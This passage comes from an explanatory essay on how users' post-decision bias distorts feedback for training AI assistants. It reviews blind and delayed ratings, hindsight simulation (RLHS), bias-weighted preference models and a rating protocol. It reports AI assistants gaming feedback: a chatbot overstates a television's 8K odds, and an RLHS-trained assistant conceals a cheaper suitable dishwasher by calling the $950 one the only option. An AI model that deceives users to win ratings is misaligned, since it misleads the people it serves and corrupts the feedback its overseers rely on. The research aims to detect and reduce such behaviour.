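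Blind rating can also measure part of the bias. The developer tells a random half of users which letter they sent and doesn't tell the rest. Any difference between the two groups' ratings of the sent letter comes from the label. This involves no deception, but it misses any fondness that persists when users don't know which letter they sent.

Independent raters have no decision to defend, and they can judge both the answer the user followed and the ones she rejected. But they cost money, users must agree to let them read private conversations, and they may be swayed by the same confident prose. They also know less about the user. GPT-4o usually failed to pick PRISM-X participants' favourite model even after reading their conversations, which suggests how much an outsider can miss. Independent raters are more useful for checking facts and reasoning than for deciding whether the nurse should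 accept a longer commute.

### Asking what happened

The nurse has more room to defend her decision when asked "How satisfied are you with the advice?" than when asked "Can you choose your own shifts?" Even if she has decided that fixed shifts suit her after all, she still has to report that they are fixed.

Nobody has shown that factual questions reduce rationalization in ratings of AI answers. The reason to use them is that satisfaction does not always match behaviour, as in the donation study. Their main drawback is that each kind of advice needs its own questions. A developer could have a model list the checkable claims in an answer when it writes the answer, so that nobody can choose the questions later to suit the result.

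Asking users whether they followed advice is less reliable than it seems. Luettgau and colleagues found that 60% of people who had only chatted about their hobbies later reported following the chatbot's advice. Some may have taken up a suggestion about gardening, but others may have been guessing or trying to please. A question about a specific fact, such as "On what date did you resign?", is harder to answer loosely. Even when users report facts accurately, the outcomes partly reflect luck, so one user's report is weak evidence of whether the advice was good.

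Delayed surveys give results time to appear, but many people never answer them. Luettgau's team kept about 95% of its paid participants for two to three weeks, but *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of the chatbot service Character.AI, and only 439 (37%) responded about a year later. Of those 439, 108 had stopped using chatbots. A survey of only active users would have missed them, and the product may have served them worst.

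The researchers used a Heckman correction, which models who responds and adjusts the results for the kinds of people likely to be missing. The correction works best with a variable that affects whether people respond but not how they would rate the answer, such as a randomly assigned number of reminders. Without such a variable, it relies heavily on assumptions about people who never replied.

Levitt partly solved the problem by asking participants to name a friend or relative whom he could also survey. About 30% did. He received at least one follow-up survey from 77% of this group, or 84% counting the friends' replies, compared with 58% of the other participants. Some of the difference is probably because people who name a friend are more committed to the study. But friends can also report facts that a participant might prefer to forget.

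Late ratings can also rise because people have grown used to the assistant, as happened over five days in the study by Akbulut and colleagues. The developer can allow for this by comparing the nurse's late rating with ratings that equally experienced users give to new answers.

Developers can offer users a chance to switch or undo a choice, and whether users accept is firmer evidence than their stated opinion. For example, a developer might let a shopper return a laptop for free, or let a programmer replace the assistant's code with another tested version. The offer may also reduce the bias, since people in Gilbert and Ebert's photography course stayed more critical of prints they could still exchange.

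Keeping something is weak evidence of liking it, though, because people put off changes they intend to make. Two months after their coin toss, Levitt's participants had made fewer changes than they had predicted, but the shortfall had disappeared by six months. A programmer may also keep code because she spent an afternoon on it, so an accepted offer is more informative to the developer than a declined one. Some outcomes are also beyond what the developer can offer, such as giving the nurse her old job back.

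### Training on simulated results

Waiting three months for each rating would make training very slow. Liang and colleagues avoid the wait with Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS), which shows the rater a simulated result before asking for a judgement.

They distinguish two values of an answer. The foresight value is what the user expects to gain, given what she believes after the conversation. The hindsight value uses a separate prediction of what will really happen:

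$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}[U(s,z)] \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P(\cdot \mid w)}[U(s,z)]$$

Here $s$ is the state of the world, such as whether a television really has 8K resolution, $z$ is the user's state of mind after the conversation, and $b$ is her beliefs about the world. $P$ is the prediction of a world model, an AI model that simulates results from its own information $w$. $U$ is how well things turn out for her, which depends on the facts and on what she decides to do.

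Suppose a shopper wants an 8K television, and buying one is worth 1 to her while buying one without 8K is worth −1. A chatbot convinces her that there is a 95% chance the set has 8K, when the real chance is 10%. If she buys it, the foresight value is 0.9 and the hindsight value is −0.8. Training on foresight value rewards the chatbot for the false claim, while training on hindsight value does not, because the claim changes her beliefs but not the world model's prediction. This protection depends on keeping the conversation out of the world model's prompt, since the sales pitch could otherwise influence the prediction too.

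To create the training data, the researchers had a simulated customer consult chatbots from two stores. The customer decided what to buy, learned whether the purchase met a fixed requirement, and then said which store had served it better. They collected 10,000 such comparisons each for shopping, choosing a restaurant and choosing an online course.

In the shopping task, they trained Llama-2-7B, a small model from 2023, with a reward model and reinforcement learning. They put satisfaction and the value of the customer's decision on scales from −1 to 1.

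| Training feedback | Satisfaction | Value of the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Before any result | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After a result simulated by a larger model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| After a result simulated by the assistant's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

With conventional training, customers were very satisfied even though most had bought the wrong product. Using simulated results removed most of this gap between satisfaction and buying the right product, even when the small model generated them.

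The gains carried over to tests unrelated to shopping, but they were smaller. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B on shopping alone and tested it on TrustLLM, a set of trustworthiness tests. RLHS raised its average accuracy on questions designed to expose made-up claims from 44% to 50%, while conventional training lowered it to 43%. A measure of how far its answers shifted to suit the user's preferences fell from 68.5% to 66.7% with RLHS and rose to 70% with conventional training. The models were small even at the time, so the direction of the results is more informative than their size.

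RLHS can also teach a model to hide things that the simulated result does not reveal. In one example, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. The assistant recommended one for $950 and said it was the only suitable option, although another suitable one cost $770. The customer learned only whether the dishwasher they bought had the right racks, so they had no reason to complain about the price. Showing the customer the facts about every option would expose this, but a world model has no comparable list of facts about the jobs the nurse might have taken.

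An AI model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer and supplied all the training feedback. To check its judgements, the researchers asked 30 people to judge each of ten scenarios, and the model agreed with the majority every time. With only ten scenarios, the true agreement rate could still be around 70%, and a stated requirement such as 8K makes these judgements easier than most.

The simulated customer had no money or pride at stake, so RLHS avoids most of the personal commitment that might bias a real buyer. Some bias may remain, because the model judged the stores after making a purchase itself, and language models can favour an option that their conversation marks as chosen. A developer could remove this risk by asking a fresh model that made no choice to judge the result. People could also judge the simulated results of a stranger's decision.

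RLHS therefore provides little evidence of how strongly real users rationalize. It also helps less where results are hard to predict. A world model can check a television's resolution against a product table, but its prediction of what the nurse's new manager will be like is only a guess.

### Correcting the ratings or the question

Some researchers leave the method of collection alone and adjust how much each comparison counts. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, add a factor $\beta$ to the Bradley–Terry formula:

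$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(r_A-r_B)}} \qquad \beta = \frac{1}{1+e^{-k(\theta-D)}}$$

An AI judge reads the question, both answers and the person's choice, then estimates the probability $D$ that the choice reflects a cognitive bias. A threshold $\theta$ and steepness $k$ are used to convert $D$ into a weight $\beta$, and a comparison with $\beta$ close to 0 has almost no influence on the reward model. With the values used for the larger dataset, $\theta = 0.4$ and $k = 30$, a choice with $D = 0.3$ gets a $\beta$ of 0.95 and one with $D = 0.5$ gets 0.05.

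The researchers trained a model on questions with known answers, where three out of four labels favoured the biased answer. The model gave the right answer 67.6% of the time, compared with 42.4% before this training and about 1.7% after training with equal weights. The improvement depended on whether the judge could recognise the bias. For types of bias the judge identified with over 85% accuracy, results improved by more than 80 percentage points. For types it identified less than 55% of the time, they improved by one point at most.

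Horter and colleagues did not test post-decision bias. They built their labels from multiple-choice questions, so no one had made or acted on a decision. One of their two datasets includes the sunk cost fallacy, but a judge can spot that error in a sentence about money already spent. A judge can't spot post-decision bias in the nurse's preference for answer A, because the preference looks the same whether or not she has resigned.

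The judge would need to know more than that the user acted. In a test on the smaller dataset, the method lost nearly all its benefit when the judge scored only the situation and not the choice. In the earlier example of directive and cautious answers, users acted on one answer in every pair, so the developer would lower $\beta$ for every pair. With $\beta$ at 0.5, the directive answer's undeserved lead would double from 0.31 to 0.62, because a lower $\beta$ represents less consistent raters, and the same win rate from less consistent raters implies a larger difference in quality.

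A more direct correction is to record which answer each user acted on, include the bonus, $b(a_A - a_B)$, in the formula during training, and leave it out when scoring new answers. With the right value of $b$, the example's reward model would correctly put the cautious answer 0.3 ahead. But the developer needs a randomized test to find $b$, and the test must ask users to compare answers, because a rise in star ratings does not convert directly into a value of $b$. If he estimated $b$ from ordinary logs, the estimate would include the selection effect, and the correction would penalise answers that users acted on because they were good.

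An easier method is to change the question. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) asked people to compare a delivery vehicle's routes across a grid. They asked some people which route they preferred, others which had "better immediate outcomes", and others which reflected "better decision-making". The distinction between outcomes and decision-making matters for hindsight ratings because a good decision can turn out badly.

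Asking about immediate outcomes shifted people's choices slightly but significantly towards the routes that had earned more points. Asking about decision-making had no significant effect, but with only nine people per group, the study could easily have missed a useful improvement. In a version where chance affected the route, with ten people per group, neither reworded question significantly shifted choices in the intended direction. One asked which path people would prefer to start with, to draw attention to both the points earned along the way and where the vehicle ended up. It instead shifted choices significantly towards better decision-making.

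Training people to judge routes by a particular rule worked better, at least on the same kind of map. In a new setting, training in the simpler rule still helped, but training in the rule about good decisions did not, perhaps because that rule was tiring to apply.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did not test AI answers or post-decision bias either, and their raters had no stake in the routes. It still seems sensible to ask the nurse separately how the job turned out and how good the advice was, given what the assistant could have known. A developer should test such wording before relying on it.

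### A protocol for the job offer

For the nurse, a developer could combine an early rating, an independent rating and a later factual report.

On Monday evening, the assistant asks her to rate its advice as soon as she has read it. The system also saves the answer's checkable claims, for example that the hospital lets nurses choose their shifts, the salary is above a certain figure and the commute takes half an hour. An independent rater who knows something about nursing then reads the conversation up to that point and rates the advice, without learning what she decided. Three months later, the developer asks whether she took the job and whether each claim turned out to be true.

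| Her early rating | Independent rating | Factual report | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Good | The advice was sound |
| High | Low | Bad | The advice sounded better than it was |
| High | High | Bad | Bad luck, or a false claim that fooled both raters |
| High | Low | Good | Good luck, or the rater missed something about her circumstances |
| Low | High | Good | Sound advice that she did not want to hear |

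One nurse's reports aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. If she and the rater both liked the advice but the shifts turned out to be fixed, the developer should check whether the assistant had any basis for its claim. The advice may have failed through bad luck, because the hospital changed its policy in May, but if the assistant invented the policy, the advice deserves a low score even though both people liked it. When the same disagreement appears across hundreds of job offers, luck is a less likely explanation, unless something like a recession affected them all.

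These three reports avoid asking her to evaluate the advice after she has resigned, so they do not show how much commitment would have raised her rating. To measure that, the developer asks a random half of users for their ratings on Wednesday instead of Monday. If Wednesday's ratings are higher while the independent ratings are the same in both halves, commitment is the likely cause. Adjusting for the independent ratings also makes the test more precise. If their correlation with users' own ratings is 0.5, the test needs a quarter fewer users.

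He could also ask how satisfied she is overall after three months. If the shifts are fixed and the pay is lower than promised, but she still gives the advice five stars, she may be defending her decision, or she may love her new colleagues. Asking what she likes about the job would help tell these explanations apart, as long as that question comes after the factual ones.

If she turned the job down, she can't give a factual report on its shifts, so the independent rating matters most. Without it, overly cautious advice would go uncriticised. For training, the developer should favour answers that do well on both the independent rating and the factual reports, use early ratings mainly for matters of taste, and keep Wednesday's ratings for measuring the bias. Only a random sample of users needs to go through all of this. The developer can use their results to find which kinds of advice get inflated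 ratings, then give ordinary thumbs ratings less weight in those areas.
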